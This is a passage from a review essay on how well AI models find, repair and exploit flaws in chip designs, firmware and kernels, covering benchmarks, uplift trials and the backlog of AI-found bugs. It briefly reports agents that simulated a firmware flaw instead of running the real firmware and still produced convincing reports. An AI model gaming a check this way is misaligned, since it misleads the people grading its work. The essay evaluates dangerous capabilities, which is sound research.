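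Peng and colleagues' agents also wrote the verifiers, which the agent in KEX-bench's task-building trial did not do. Simulation gives better evidence than many earlier chip benchmarks had, because those benchmarks' builders often checked only that the code had changed or matched a known pattern, without checking whether anyone could trigger the flaw.

### What the models could find and repair

Peng and colleagues gave nine models the flawed components. Each model had to detect any flaw in the design, classify it, mark the faulty lines and write a repair. The table shows results for the six best-known models when they could also search a catalogue of hardware weaknesses. The last column shows results when the models were given the flaw's type and location. All figures are percentages except the overall score.

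| Model | Detected | Repaired | Overall score (of 100) | Repaired when told type and location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 73.89 | 70.94 | 59.83 | 97.82 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.18 | 63.02 | 50.52 | 95.88 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 69.25 | 60.53 | 47.66 | 92.98 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.45 | 42.96 | 34.49 | 97.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.62 | 27.63 | 21.84 | 75.37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.93 | 25.74 | 19.85 | 72.66 |

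Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest detection rate but repaired only about a quarter of the flaws. It scored less than 5 out of 100 for marking the right lines, so it often flagged a design as flawed without locating the flaw. Peng and colleagues also tested the models on the 270 original designs but don't report a separate false-alarm rate, so it is hard to tell whether Opus 5.5 is good at recognizing flaws or flags most designs as flawed.

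Finding the flaw seems much harder than fixing it. Giving the models the flaw's type and location nearly tripled Opus 5.5's repair rate and more than doubled GPT-6 Astra's.

The scores also depended heavily on how the researchers posed the task. In the full sequence of tasks without the catalogue, GPT-6 Astra scored 22 for marking the right lines and Gemini 4 Argon scored 55. When Peng and colleagues told the models that a flaw existed and asked only where it was, GPT-6 Astra scored 69 and Gemini 33. In the second test, both models marked about 89% of the faulty lines, but Gemini also marked many more sound lines. An evaluator who ran only one of these tests could have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model is better at finding chip flaws.

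Access to the catalogue helped all nine models name the type of flaw, but it improved repairs for only five and made them worse for the other four. Gemini's repair rate, for example, fell from 75.30% to 70.94%. Written hardware knowledge can therefore make a model's diagnosis sound more expert without improving its repair.

### How the score is calculated

The overall score combines four results for each flaw. The type score *d* is 1 if the model's first guess is correct, 1/2 if the second is, and so on down to 1/5, or 0 if none of its five guesses is correct. The location score *l* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the marked lines match the faulty ones. Together they give a diagnosis score:

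*q* = 0.6*d* + 0.3*l* + 0.1 min(*d*, *l*)

The other two results concern the repair. If the repaired design still works normally, *f* is 1, and if it obeys the security rule, *s* is 1. Otherwise they are 0. The score for the flaw is

23*q* + 15*f* + 24*s* + 11*fs* + 27*qfs*.

Of the 100 points, 77 depend on the repair, and the detection rate doesn't count. A perfect diagnosis earns 23 points if the repair fails both tests, while a working repair earns 50 even if the diagnosis is completely wrong. Ranking the nine models by overall score gives the same order as ranking them by repair rate. Ranking them by detection rate would put Opus 5.5 first and Gemini fourth.

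Peng and colleagues chose the weights so that complete repairs would always score higher than incomplete ones. This weighting suits a company that wants AI to fix its designs before manufacture, but it is less useful for evaluating dangerous capabilities, because an attacker has to find a flaw but doesn't have to repair it. Opus 5.5's overall score of 19.85 is therefore weak evidence that it would be of little help to an attacker. The separate detection and location scores are more relevant, though none of the tasks requires a model to exploit a flaw.

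### Can an AI-built benchmark be trusted?

Of the 413 flaws, 331 change a single line in one place. With the catalogue, GPT-6.1-Sol scored 11.8 points higher on the more spread-out flaws than on the single-line ones, and Gemini scored 9.2 points higher, so single-line flaws aren't always easier to find and fix. But a changed line is at least present in the code for a model to find, unlike a protection the designer forgot to include.

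Real chip projects have many flaws of this second kind. *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on the code of roots of trust, the parts of a computer that check its firmware before letting it run. Using Gemini 4 Argon, the system found 17 of 34 known security bugs in the firmware of one such project, Caliptra. Most of the bugs it missed violated outside standards or rules about what must stay locked across a restart. Someone reading the code alone would have no reason to expect those rules.

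GPT-6.1-Sol ran all the agents that built SecRTL-Bench and was also one of the models tested. It came third, so building the benchmark gave it no obvious advantage. But the benchmark can contain only flaws that GPT-6.1-Sol was able to think of, test and repair. Harder flaws would have been left out, so a high score doesn't show how well a model would do on them. Peng and colleagues could check for this by having a different model build a second set.

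AI companies' safeguards may also limit who can build such benchmarks. MacDonald and colleagues considered inserting flaws into copies of root-of-trust projects, but in early experiments the models often refused.

Peng and colleagues don't describe having human specialists review the flaws. A specialist could judge whether engineers really make such mistakes and whether the chip needs the AI-written security rule. A specialist might also find flaws in the "clean" originals. MacDonald and colleagues' agents found five previously unknown security bugs in the top-level design of OpenTitan, one of the projects that SecRTL-Bench draws its components from, and OpenTitan's maintainers confirmed all five. A benchmark that treats the original design as sound would mark a model wrong for reporting a real bug like these.

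Reviewing a random sample of the 413 flaws would be enough. If a specialist checked 50 and found them all valid, the share of invalid flaws in the whole set would probably be below 6%, by the same formula as for a model that fails every task. At an hour per flaw (an invented figure), the review would take one person little more than a week.

One reviewer might not be enough, however. In MacDonald and colleagues' study, more than one Caliptra maintainer judged 56 of the AI's findings, and they agreed only 51% of the time, no better than chance. One maintainer counted a missing protection as a bug, while another gave more weight to whether an attacker could exploit it. The researchers rechecked the code to settle the 26 disputes and decided that 20 of the findings were real. In five of the other six, the maintainer who objected had noticed a safeguard that a colleague missed.

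Specialists can also help by writing down what they know. MacDonald and colleagues gave their agents a summary, at most 90 lines long, of each project's security goals and likely attacks. With the summary, all 24 findings from three scans of Caliptra's main firmware using Gemini 3.8 Flash were real, compared with 16 of 21 without it. A few pages from a specialist can therefore improve many later scans, and writing them takes much less work than checking every result.

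### When the original design is public

SecRTL-Bench's components are all open source, so the original code may be in a model's training data. The model could then find an inserted flaw by detecting what had changed, without working out why the change is dangerous.

The organizers of the HackTheSilicon hardware-hacking competitions insert flaws into public chip designs and ask contestants to find them. Contestants could always compare the flawed design with the original, so the organizers also required a technical report on each flaw to show that the contestant understood it, but AI models can now write convincing reports.

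*AttackonCTF* (Rostami, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this shortcut helps. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, both now more than a year old, on 50 flaws from three 2025 competitions, all based on OpenTitan. The models found 83% of the flaws when they saw only the differences between the flawed and original code, and 75% to 77% when they saw the full flawed code and could look up the original project.

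The researchers then had an AI model reword the code around the flaws by renaming signals, rearranging logic and adding harmless changes. A separate program checked that the circuit still behaved the same. After the heaviest rewording, the models still found about half of the flaws, but they raised many more false alarms, and the share of their reports that described a real flaw fell from nearly 70% to about 15%.

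Rostami and colleagues conclude that the models mostly compare code instead of reasoning about security. The results show that the models relied heavily on comparison, but don't rule out that they also reasoned about security. Every set-up gave them either the differences or access to the original project, so the experiment doesn't measure how well they do with the flawed code alone. The rewording also created many more differences to examine, which could lead even a model that reasons fairly well to raise false alarms.

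SecRTL-Bench may have the same weakness, since 59 of its flaws are in OpenTitan. Rewording its designs in the same way and rerunning the models would show how much of their success comes from memory. This would take almost no specialist time, because software can check that the reworded circuits are equivalent to the originals.

### How little hardware code is public

Researchers keep using the same few projects because companies rarely publish their chip designs. The shortage of public designs also affects the models, which learn mostly from software languages such as C, Python and Java. *SecureRAG-RTL* (Hasan, Airehenbuwa and colleagues, 2026) tried to make up for this by giving models relevant entries from the CWE catalogue. The system summarizes a design, picks the ten weakness types that seem most relevant and asks the model whether each one is present.

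Researchers tested 18 models on just 14 chip designs. Some of the flaws in the designs came from a 2021 hacking competition, and the researchers inserted the rest. The six most capable models, from the GPT and Gemini families, found half of the flaws on average without help and about 90% with it. Help raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 7 of 14 to all 14, and small models' scores from 14% to 40%.

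The test has 14 designs, each worth seven percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. Even a perfect score is consistent with a true success rate as low as 81%. Hasan and colleagues also don't report how often the models flagged corrected designs as flawed. A model that flagged most of the ten suggested weaknesses would score very well on a test in which every design has a flaw.

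The system helped much more in this study than the catalogue did in Peng and colleagues' study, perhaps partly because Hasan and colleagues mainly tested whether the model could recognize the type of weakness. Written knowledge also helped with that in SecRTL-Bench.

### Firmware findings without a running device

Benchmark builders can't easily plant flaws in commercial firmware, because they usually have only the compiled files. In *LLMs as Firmware Experts*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for existing flaws instead. They analyzed 49 firmware images, with about 64,000 files in total, from Netgear, D-Link, TP-Link and Tenda. Most of the images were for routers and cameras. Their system, FIRMHIVE, lets an agent create further agents to examine parts of a complicated folder or program.

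FIRMHIVE raised 1,802 alerts. Mango and SaTC, two specialized analysis tools that don't use language models, raised 1,109 and 644 on the same images. With the same model as FIRMHIVE, DeepSeek-V3.1, simpler ways of organizing AI agents averaged one or two alerts per image, compared with FIRMHIVE's 37. Replacing DeepSeek with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Flash on a subset of 10 images changed the results much less. For these older models, good elicitation apparently mattered more than the choice of model.

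Zhang and colleagues checked a random sample of 300 alerts by hand to see how many were real vulnerabilities. Of the 200 that FIRMHIVE had accepted as real, they confirmed 142, or 71%. Of the 100 it had dismissed, 26 were real. If the 71% holds for all 1,802 alerts, about 1,280 are real. At the 48% precision that Zhang and colleagues report for Mango, about 530 of its alerts would be real.

These checks relied on people reading the firmware's code, and FIRMHIVE's tools also read the files without running them. An expert reading code can often follow an attacker's input through a program to a dangerous operation, but may miss a safeguard elsewhere or a setting that turns the feature off on the real device. Checking this way is also slow. If each alert took half an hour (an invented figure), the sample would have taken 150 hours and the full set about 900.

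### Why grading firmware requires running it

An automatic verifier for firmware has to observe what the device's software does. In many runs in the study by He and colleagues, the agent simulated the flaw instead of running the real firmware, and it often produced genuine crashes and a convincing report. The graders therefore gave credit for the last two stages, running the service and triggering the flaw, only if the agent had used the original program.

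The evidence needed to confirm a flaw depends on the type of flaw. A memory error should crash the program, and a flaw that lets an attacker run commands should leave a visible effect. A login bypass is harder to verify because someone has to compare what the device allows with and without a valid login.

Sixteen runs triggered a flaw in the real software, and in twelve of them the firmware was easier to run. In six of those twelve, the router had the same type of processor as the test computer, so the agent didn't need to emulate a different one. The other six used MikroTik software that was already emulator-ready. In the remaining four runs, all by the Chinese model GLM-5.2, the agent had to build substitutes for missing parts of the device. An AI model did the grading, and He and colleagues supported its reliability with selected examples rather than a full human check.

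Running the firmware in an emulator doesn't always show whether a flaw is real. On one of MacDonald and colleagues' targets, an agent's test seemed to prove a flaw by using a software substitute for the hardware. Both maintainers rejected the finding because the real circuit blocks the access that the substitute had allowed. Tests can also fail to confirm real flaws. No test in the team's simulators could demonstrate the danger of a missing protection against physical interference. Their chip simulations also covered only individual modules, so some flaws that involve the whole chip stayed unconfirmed.

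Ordinary mistakes can go unnoticed until the software interacts with hardware. *EmbedGym* (2026), a benchmark for writing firmware, includes a case where an agent set the wrong control bit for a light sensor, so its ultraviolet reading was always zero. The code compiled without errors, and an agent with no other feedback submitted it immediately. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026), an agent withdrew a report of a Bluetooth flaw after seeing how the device behaved.

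AI agents can easily write tests for a chip component because the simulator already exists, but for a router, someone has to build an equivalent first.

### Physical measurement and interference

Some attacks on chips require laboratory equipment. An attacker may measure a chip's power use to learn a secret key, or briefly disturb the chip to cause an error. RTL simulations like those in SecRTL-Bench can't show whether either attack would work on a finished chip.

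No public benchmark appears to compare general AI models on such attacks across a range of real chips. The closest work consists of separate studies and demonstrations. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) built an AI agent that carries out standard assessments of whether a device's timing or power use leaks secrets, a job they say "still relies on human experts". The system in *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (2026) looks for leaks through an app on an iPhone, without probing the chip.

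In *GlitchLab*, Hossain, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) tested automated ways to cause useful errors on three physical boards of the same model by disturbing the power supply. Specialized search algorithms, not a language model, chose the settings. Both methods succeeded in every test, but one reproduced the error at least seven times as often as the other, which found 30% more of the settings that cause it in an encryption test. Hossain and colleagues warn that someone who reports only one of these measures could recommend the wrong method.

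At a conference in July 2026, SETH Lab's *Autonomous LLM Silicon Red-Teaming & Hardware Exploitation Challenge* invited AI agents to attack chip designs before manufacture, from RTL down to the physical level. The same month, Plogas's *Agent Smith Gets Hardware* demonstrated agents that work through the debug port of one cheap connected device, but it gave no score for comparing models.

As with hardware drivers, the lack of a larger test could be due as much to the cost of equipment as to a shortage of specialists. Zhou and colleagues' agent might reduce the expert time such tests need, but it wouldn't make the equipment cheaper.

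## What happens when specialists and novices work with AI

Most benchmarks for kernels, chips and firmware test a model working alone. In practice, a person usually chooses the target, sets up the tools and decides whether to believe the result. If AI lets novices do a specialist's work, evaluators could build and judge tests of low-level systems with the staff they can hire, but if it mainly makes specialists faster, they still have to find specialists.

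The evidence comes partly from teams describing what they achieved with AI and partly from studies comparing people who had AI help with people who didn't.

### Arizona State's work on kernels, drivers and firmware

Researchers at Arizona State University published the broadest case report, *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, in October 2026. They used AI agents to look for flaws in the Linux kernel, Apple's kernel, Windows drivers, firmware and web applications. In Linux they found about 200 distinct crashes, and more than 20 of the bugs have received CVE numbers. They used Claude Opus 4.6 for the Linux and Apple kernels, so newer models might need less help.

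One of the Linux bugs had gone undetected through more than four years of fuzzing and code review. After the AI-guided fuzzer triggered it, the agent worked out the cause in several hours without human help. Turning the bug into an exploit was harder because one of the kernel's protections kept blocking the attack, and the agent spent two days failing to get around it. A human expert then read the code and supplied the missing step, which used a part of the kernel unrelated to the bug. The agent did most of the remaining work, and the exploit won $10,000 from Google's kernelCTF program.

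The expert also saved time by seeing beforehand that a publicly known technique didn't suit the bug, whereas the agent would try it and learn this from the resulting error. The researchers conclude that complex bugs in a hardened Linux kernel still require human expertise at critical steps. That may no longer be true of the newest models. In OpenAI's September test, GPT-6 Astra took full control of a hardened kernel without any ideas from experts. But the bugs were different, so GPT-6 Astra might also have missed the step that Opus 4.6 missed.

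The agents seem to have needed less help with Apple's kernel. The researchers told them which modules to examine and which types of bug to look for, and gave them a version of the kernel that detects memory errors. One flaw was more than ten years old, and an attacker could trigger it over a network. To confirm it, the agent wrote its own version of a complicated communication protocol because existing software wasn't flexible enough. Another time, the researchers forgot to start the analysis tool they had told the agent to use, and the agent switched to a basic disassembler and still found problems.

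Most of the flaws the agents suspected in Windows drivers were false, and a person still had to triage them. The team put much of its expertise into the tools. It used angr, an analysis program that some team members had helped create, and added information about Windows' internal data structures so that the agents would make fewer mistakes. It also had the agents use angr to check whether a suspected flaw could be reached. A novice with the same model and ordinary tools would probably have received more false leads and been worse at recognizing them.

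The firmware agent needed people to handle the devices. It also asked the researchers to buy a Bluetooth sniffer, which records radio traffic, and recommended brands and models. The recorded traffic showed that an encryption flaw the agent had reported wasn't real, because the firmware's settings never activated the relevant code. The agent withdrew the report, but it had checked the flaw only because a person insisted. FIRMHIVE also produced many false alerts that only manual review exposed.

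The researchers don't report how many hours the experts spent or how many suspected flaws turned out to be false on each target. Their results show what a skilled team can do with agents, but they can't be used to calculate a success rate.

### Expert teams at Calif and Microsoft

In May 2026, Calif, a small security company, announced what it believes is the first public kernel exploit to defeat the memory protection in Apple's M5 chip. Apple had spent five years building that protection to stop this kind of attack. Bruce Dang found the bugs on April 25, Dion Blazakis joined the company two days later, and Josh Maine built the tools. By May 1 they could go from an ordinary user account to full control of the computer.

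Anthropic's Mythos Preview helped find the bugs and assisted throughout. Calif says the model found them quickly because they belonged to known types, but that bypassing such a new protection required human expertise. The team wanted to see what the best models could do when paired with experts, so it had no comparison group. Without one, it is unclear whether the AI saved these three people a few days or several months. Calif also saved the technical details for a 55-page report, to be published after Apple's fix, so its May account doesn't show which steps the model took by itself.

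AI played a smaller part in an earlier project on bootloaders. In March 2025, Microsoft described how its researchers had used the AI assistant Security Copilot to examine GRUB2, a bootloader common on Linux computers. They asked it for the five most pressing security problems in one module. They checked the answers by hand and found that three were false, one was not exploitable and one was a real vulnerability.

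The researchers then had the assistant look for the same mistake elsewhere in GRUB2 and for similar code in other projects, which led them to U-Boot and Barebox, two bootloaders used in embedded devices. The project produced 20 CVE entries, and Microsoft estimates that the assistant saved about a week. But the team also used fuzzing, automated code analysis and manual review, and Microsoft doesn't say how many of the 20 flaws the assistant found. A novice who received the same five suggestions would have had trouble telling which one mattered.

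### Working exploits overnight

Specialists were involved in all of those projects, but Anthropic has reported successes without them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find remote code execution vulnerabilities, which let an attacker run code on someone else's machine over a network. The engineers left it running overnight and had a complete, working exploit in the morning.

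The post doesn't report how many engineers tried this, how many nights produced nothing, or which programs they targeted. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of success, an engineer who tried on 20 nights would have a 64% chance of getting at least one exploit. The story could therefore be accurate even if most attempts failed. An attacker can also keep trying, so a low success rate wouldn't make the result harmless.

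The rest of the post gives some idea of the likely targets. In Anthropic's usual set-up, the model received a program's source code, a working copy of the program and a one-paragraph request to find a vulnerability. With no human help after that request, Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in the kernel of FreeBSD, another open-source operating system, and wrote an exploit that gave full control of a machine over the network.

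The Linux kernel was harder to attack. After several thousand scans, the model had found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it couldn't exploit any of them. It did produce nearly a dozen exploits that combined several flaws, but these required an existing account on the machine. The engineers' overnight successes were therefore probably not remote attacks on Linux. Carlini and colleagues also mention firmware flaws that let them take full control of smartphones, but they don't say that anyone without security training found those.

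Anthropic's engineers are not typical novices. They presumably write software for a living, they had access to a model the public couldn't use, and they may have borrowed the set-up built by the company's security researchers.

Even so, a novice can judge an exploit more easily than a suspected bug. Carlini and colleagues say they aren't kernel developers and may have misunderstood some details of the model's Linux exploits, but they are confident that the exploits work because running them gives full control of the machine. A novice could make the same check without understanding the kernel, as long as they had the target running. If the target were router firmware that won't start in an emulator, they would need the router or an expert's opinion.

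Novices may also get less help with unusual systems. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that models do best on software resembling their training data, such as browsers and the Linux kernel, and that Mythos is probably weakest on things like medical device firmware and older embedded systems. An attacker who already knew such a field could make up for this weakness and use the model to do much more. If so, specialists would gain more than novices from AI on obscure firmware. This prediction is based on how models learn, and none of the trials below tested it.

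### Trials in reverse engineering

To measure how much AI adds, researchers need to know how people perform without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the usual term for this effect is "uplift", the change in a person's ability or performance that results from access to AI.

The trial closest to firmware work concerned reverse engineering, or working out what a compiled program does without its source code. For *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) recruited 24 self-described experts and 24 self-described novices. Even the novices had two years' experience on average, compared with six for the experts.

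Each participant analyzed two programs of fewer than 500 lines, one imitating a server and the other an encrypted file manager. The researchers gave them AI help on one, chosen at random. Participants could read the code in a decompiler, which turns machine code into something like source code, but they couldn't run the programs. They then explained in writing how to obtain a secret each program protected. Two researchers graded the explanations out of 8, and the team divided each score by the minutes taken.

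Novices averaged 0.07 points per minute with AI and 0.04 without it, which Basque and colleagues report as an improvement of about 98%. The size of that gain is uncertain because another comparison in the paper gives the novices' rate without AI as 0.06, which would make the improvement much smaller. Experts improved only slightly, by an amount that could have been chance. With AI, the novices' rate was not significantly different from the experts', but each group had only 24 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

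With AI, the experts got through four well-known algorithms much faster but took more than three times as long on two functions that were unique to these programs. Low-level specialists may likewise see less benefit, because much of what they know is specific to one device or subsystem.

The AI sometimes misled participants. Three reported a memory error that didn't exist because the AI had suggested it, and they spent more than three times the average time on the functions involved. People who used the vulnerability-finding feature more tended to score lower, though this could be because weaker analysts relied on it more. AI also didn't help every novice equally. Five of the ten participants who did best with AI were novices, but so were nine of the ten who did worst.

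The participants used models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) later tested nine newer models, working alone, on the same two programs. The table shows average scores out of 7 for the people in the original study and for four of the models. The researchers ranked people by points per minute.

| Who analyzed the program | Server | File manager |
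|---|---|---|
| Top 10 people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Bottom 10 people | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |

GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 matched the best people in about 11 minutes per program, while the top ten people took 75 minutes on the server and 47 on the file manager. A novice could probably do better on these programs by giving a current model the whole job than the original novices did by asking GPT-4o about individual functions. But both programs are public, so the newer models may have seen them during training.

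Doria and colleagues didn't test people working with the new models, so it isn't known whether a novice would notice a model's mistakes, or whether an expert with a model would do better than the model alone.

Elicitation also affected scores here. Gemma 4, which is small enough to run on a single graphics processor, scored 3.2 on the server program when it had to request pieces of code through a tool, and 6.8 when it was given the whole decompiled program at once. A person who knew to prepare the code this way could get an expert-level answer from a fairly weak model. The method doesn't always work on larger software, because some programs are too big to give to a model whole. Doria and colleagues measured 4,000 real programs and found that 39.1% of those in the largest size group were too big for a model that can take in a million tokens at once.

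### Trials of hacking tasks

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports a larger trial of whether AI helps people carry out attacks. The team ran the trial at RAND, a research institute, for the UK AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted challenges in network operations, operating-system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half of them had AI chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

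The challenges formed three attack chains, each a series of steps towards a complete break-in. Hardly anyone finished the two harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with a technical background. Most of the trial's estimates weren't statistically significant.

A trial with 157 participants can't measure an 18-point gain precisely. If the participants had been split evenly into four groups (novices and technical people, each with and without AI), each group would have had about 39 people. If 40% of novices finished without AI (an invented figure) and 58% finished with it, the margin of error on the difference would be about 22 points either way. The estimate of how much more novices gained than technical people would have an even wider margin.

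AI helped novices most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that it taught them basic skills or motivated them to continue. Refusals hindered some participants. Half of those with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of that group needed three or more follow-ups.

These results were out of date before RAND published them in May. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, both available by April. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total, while the human participants had been given eight hours. The agents' instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person intervened only when a process got stuck.

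The models were now newer than those in the first study and could run commands themselves, whereas a person using a chatbot has to understand its advice well enough to carry it out. The first study alone might have led readers to conclude that AI was little help to novices.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone able to install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. They didn't test this with novices, though, and a researcher may notice a stuck process or a poor instruction that a novice would miss. In one case, an agent used progress that another model had left on the target. The targets had no defenders, and the challenges had no category for firmware.

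### When AI helps experts more than novices

In both the reverse-engineering study and the RAND trial, novices appeared to gain more than experienced people. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (IT Brief New Zealand, 2026) reports the opposite pattern in a hacking competition, where the training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that didn't, over three days and 36 challenges. Experienced teams were considerably more productive with AI, while less skilled teams got weaker results.

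The teams don't appear to have been randomly assigned to the two groups, so the less skilled teams with AI may have been weaker to begin with. Hack The Box also has a commercial interest in the subject. It published the data for security executives under the title *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*.

The difference may come from the tasks people had to do. In the study by Basque and colleagues, the AI mostly explained code that the participant was already reading. Someone directing an agent through a competition has to choose which challenges to give it and notice when it has stopped making progress, and experience probably helps with both.

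Novices also differ in how they use AI. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), novices who delegated blindly to the AI succeeded 13% of the time, compared with 27% for novices overall. Some novices kept regenerating answers, hoping one would work. Novices who asked for explanations and persisted after failures scored higher than the others, but they may simply have been more capable or motivated.

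Individual cases are even harder to generalize from. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) followed one undergraduate with no hacking experience who used an AI agent on challenges from a national competition. Such a study can show in detail where one beginner gets stuck, but another student might get stuck elsewhere.

### Testing novices on firmware

Newer models don't necessarily give every novice more help, because some have safeguards. Fable 5.1, for example, blocks searches of compiled programs, which affects most firmware. The Arizona State researchers complain that such safeguards hampered their work even when a company had verified them as security researchers, and sometimes switched models mid-task. A novice without special access might therefore get less help with a router than a test of the unrestricted model would suggest. Open-weight models such as Kimi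 K3 are harder to restrict because people can run them on their own machines.

None of these trials compared novices and specialists on a kernel, a chip design or a real device's firmware. Researchers could do this by giving both groups the same routers and randomly assigning half of each group to use a current AI agent while the other half works without AI. They should count false reports as well as confirmed flaws, since a novice who reports two real flaws and thirty false ones would create a lot of work for whoever checks them.

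Specialists would have to take part in this trial and probably grade it too. Basque and colleagues ran their study online partly because expert reverse engineers are hard to find and schedule, and firmware specialists would probably be even harder. By the time the team presented its results in February 2026, companies had replaced the models used in the study. A firmware trial that took as long would have the same problem.

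## Who checks the bugs that AI finds

AI models can now find suspected flaws much faster than people can confirm them. Anthropic publishes running totals of the flaws its models find in open-source software, and these show at which stage the backlog forms. The Linux kernel's developers face the same problem with the reports they receive, because anyone can use an AI model to search their code for flaws and send them the results.

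### From suspected flaw to fix

Anthropic (2026) keeps its totals on a public dashboard. A candidate finding is any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that a Claude model produces, before anyone has checked it. Anthropic passes some candidates to one of six outside security firms, which reproduces the problem, decides whether it is real, rates its severity and writes a report for the project's maintainers. It sends others straight to the maintainers, sometimes because they asked for unchecked findings.

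The table compares the totals for November 2, 2026, with those for May 22, which come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

| Stage | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
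| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Anthropic calls independent human triage and review the "rate limiting step". Over the 164 days between the two dates, its models added about 91 candidates a day and the outside firms reviewed about 27. The number of candidates that no outside firm had reviewed rose from 21,119 to 31,590. At 27 a day, the firms would need about three years to review them all, even if the models found nothing new.

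If one reviewer could handle two findings per working day (an invented figure), the firms would need about 19 people to maintain their current pace and about 64 to keep up with the new candidates. Anthropic could presumably afford 45 more reviewers, so a lack of money probably doesn't explain the backlog. Suitable reviewers may be hard to find, or Anthropic may see little point in confirming more flaws than maintainers can fix.

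Some evidence supports the second explanation. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but maintainers had received only 1,862 reports that a firm had reviewed. Some of the other 4,147 need no report, since Anthropic also counts a finding as confirmed if somebody had already reported it or if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. But Anthropic says many confirmed bugs are still waiting because of "capacity limitations". In May, several maintainers told the company they were short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly so they had time to design patches.

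Patches are also falling behind reports. Between May and November, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about three, so the number of reported but unpatched flaws roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. The true number is probably somewhat lower, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and Anthropic can miss the fix.

When Anthropic sends findings directly to maintainers, the work of checking them moves from firms it hired to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. In April, Anthropic said it had contractors validate every report before sending it, and that it might eventually have to relax this requirement. By November, it had sent 63% of the reports without outside review.

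### How far to trust the totals

Anthropic changed what it counted between the two dates. The May candidate total covered Mythos Preview, whereas the November total also includes other Claude models and goes back to November 2025. Some of the apparent growth may therefore come from older findings, in which case the figure of 91 new candidates a day is too high. Reports may have grown more than the totals show, because Anthropic found that many reported flaws duplicated its own earlier findings and stopped counting them. As a result, three of the November totals were lower than October's, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

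The 94.2% confirmation rate is also a poor guide to the remaining candidates. Anthropic prioritizes candidates its models rate high or critical, so the reviewed ones aren't a random sample. In May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202 candidates with those ratings, but only about 150 of the roughly 16,800 rated medium or low. Echo, a software supply chain company that analyzed the May figures, warned that the confirmation rate might reflect only the quality of the best candidates.

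The 31,590 unreviewed candidates include almost 30,000 real flaws if 94% are real, but about 15,800 if half are. Reviewing a few hundred of them, chosen at random, would narrow this range with little effort, since the firms already review that many in two weeks.

### How many of the flaws are in kernels or devices

By November, maintainers and other authorities had issued 230 CVE numbers for findings in the program, and Anthropic had listed 95 of them publicly. Five of the 95 are for operating-system kernels, two for Linux and three for FreeBSD. They come from four findings, because one FreeBSD finding received two numbers. All five are rated high severity.

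Another 17 are in software that often runs inside devices. Thirteen are in wolfSSL, a cryptography library; two are in dnsmasq, a small network service common in home routers; and two are in open62541, a library for communication between industrial machines. None of the 95 is in a bootloader or a chip design.

The 17 flaws in device software are easier to check than most firmware flaws because the source code is public and a reviewer can run the software on an ordinary computer, without the router or the factory machine. Anthropic's program covers only open-source software, so it excludes the hard cases, such as a proprietary web server that starts only on one manufacturer's camera. Its totals are therefore almost no help in estimating how long it would take to check the same number of findings in commercial firmware.

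The public list may also underrepresent kernels. Anthropic names a project only after the disclosure period ends, so projects that are slow to fix flaws appear later. If kernel flaws take longer than average to fix, they will be overrepresented among the 135 CVE numbers not yet listed.

### Whether the severity ratings hold up

There are far more candidate bugs than reviewers, so someone has to decide which to check first. Anthropic relies partly on Claude's own severity ratings, and the published checks of those ratings seem to disagree.

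| Check | Findings compared | Who gave the second rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | 198 reports | Contractors | 89% matched exactly |
| Anthropic, May | 1,752 rated high or critical | Outside firms, sometimes Anthropic | 62.4% confirmed as high or critical |
| Echo | 27 with CVE numbers | Maintainers and independent scoring | 1 of 8 critical ratings held |
| Anthropic, November | 1,868 | Outside firms | 88.0% matched exactly |

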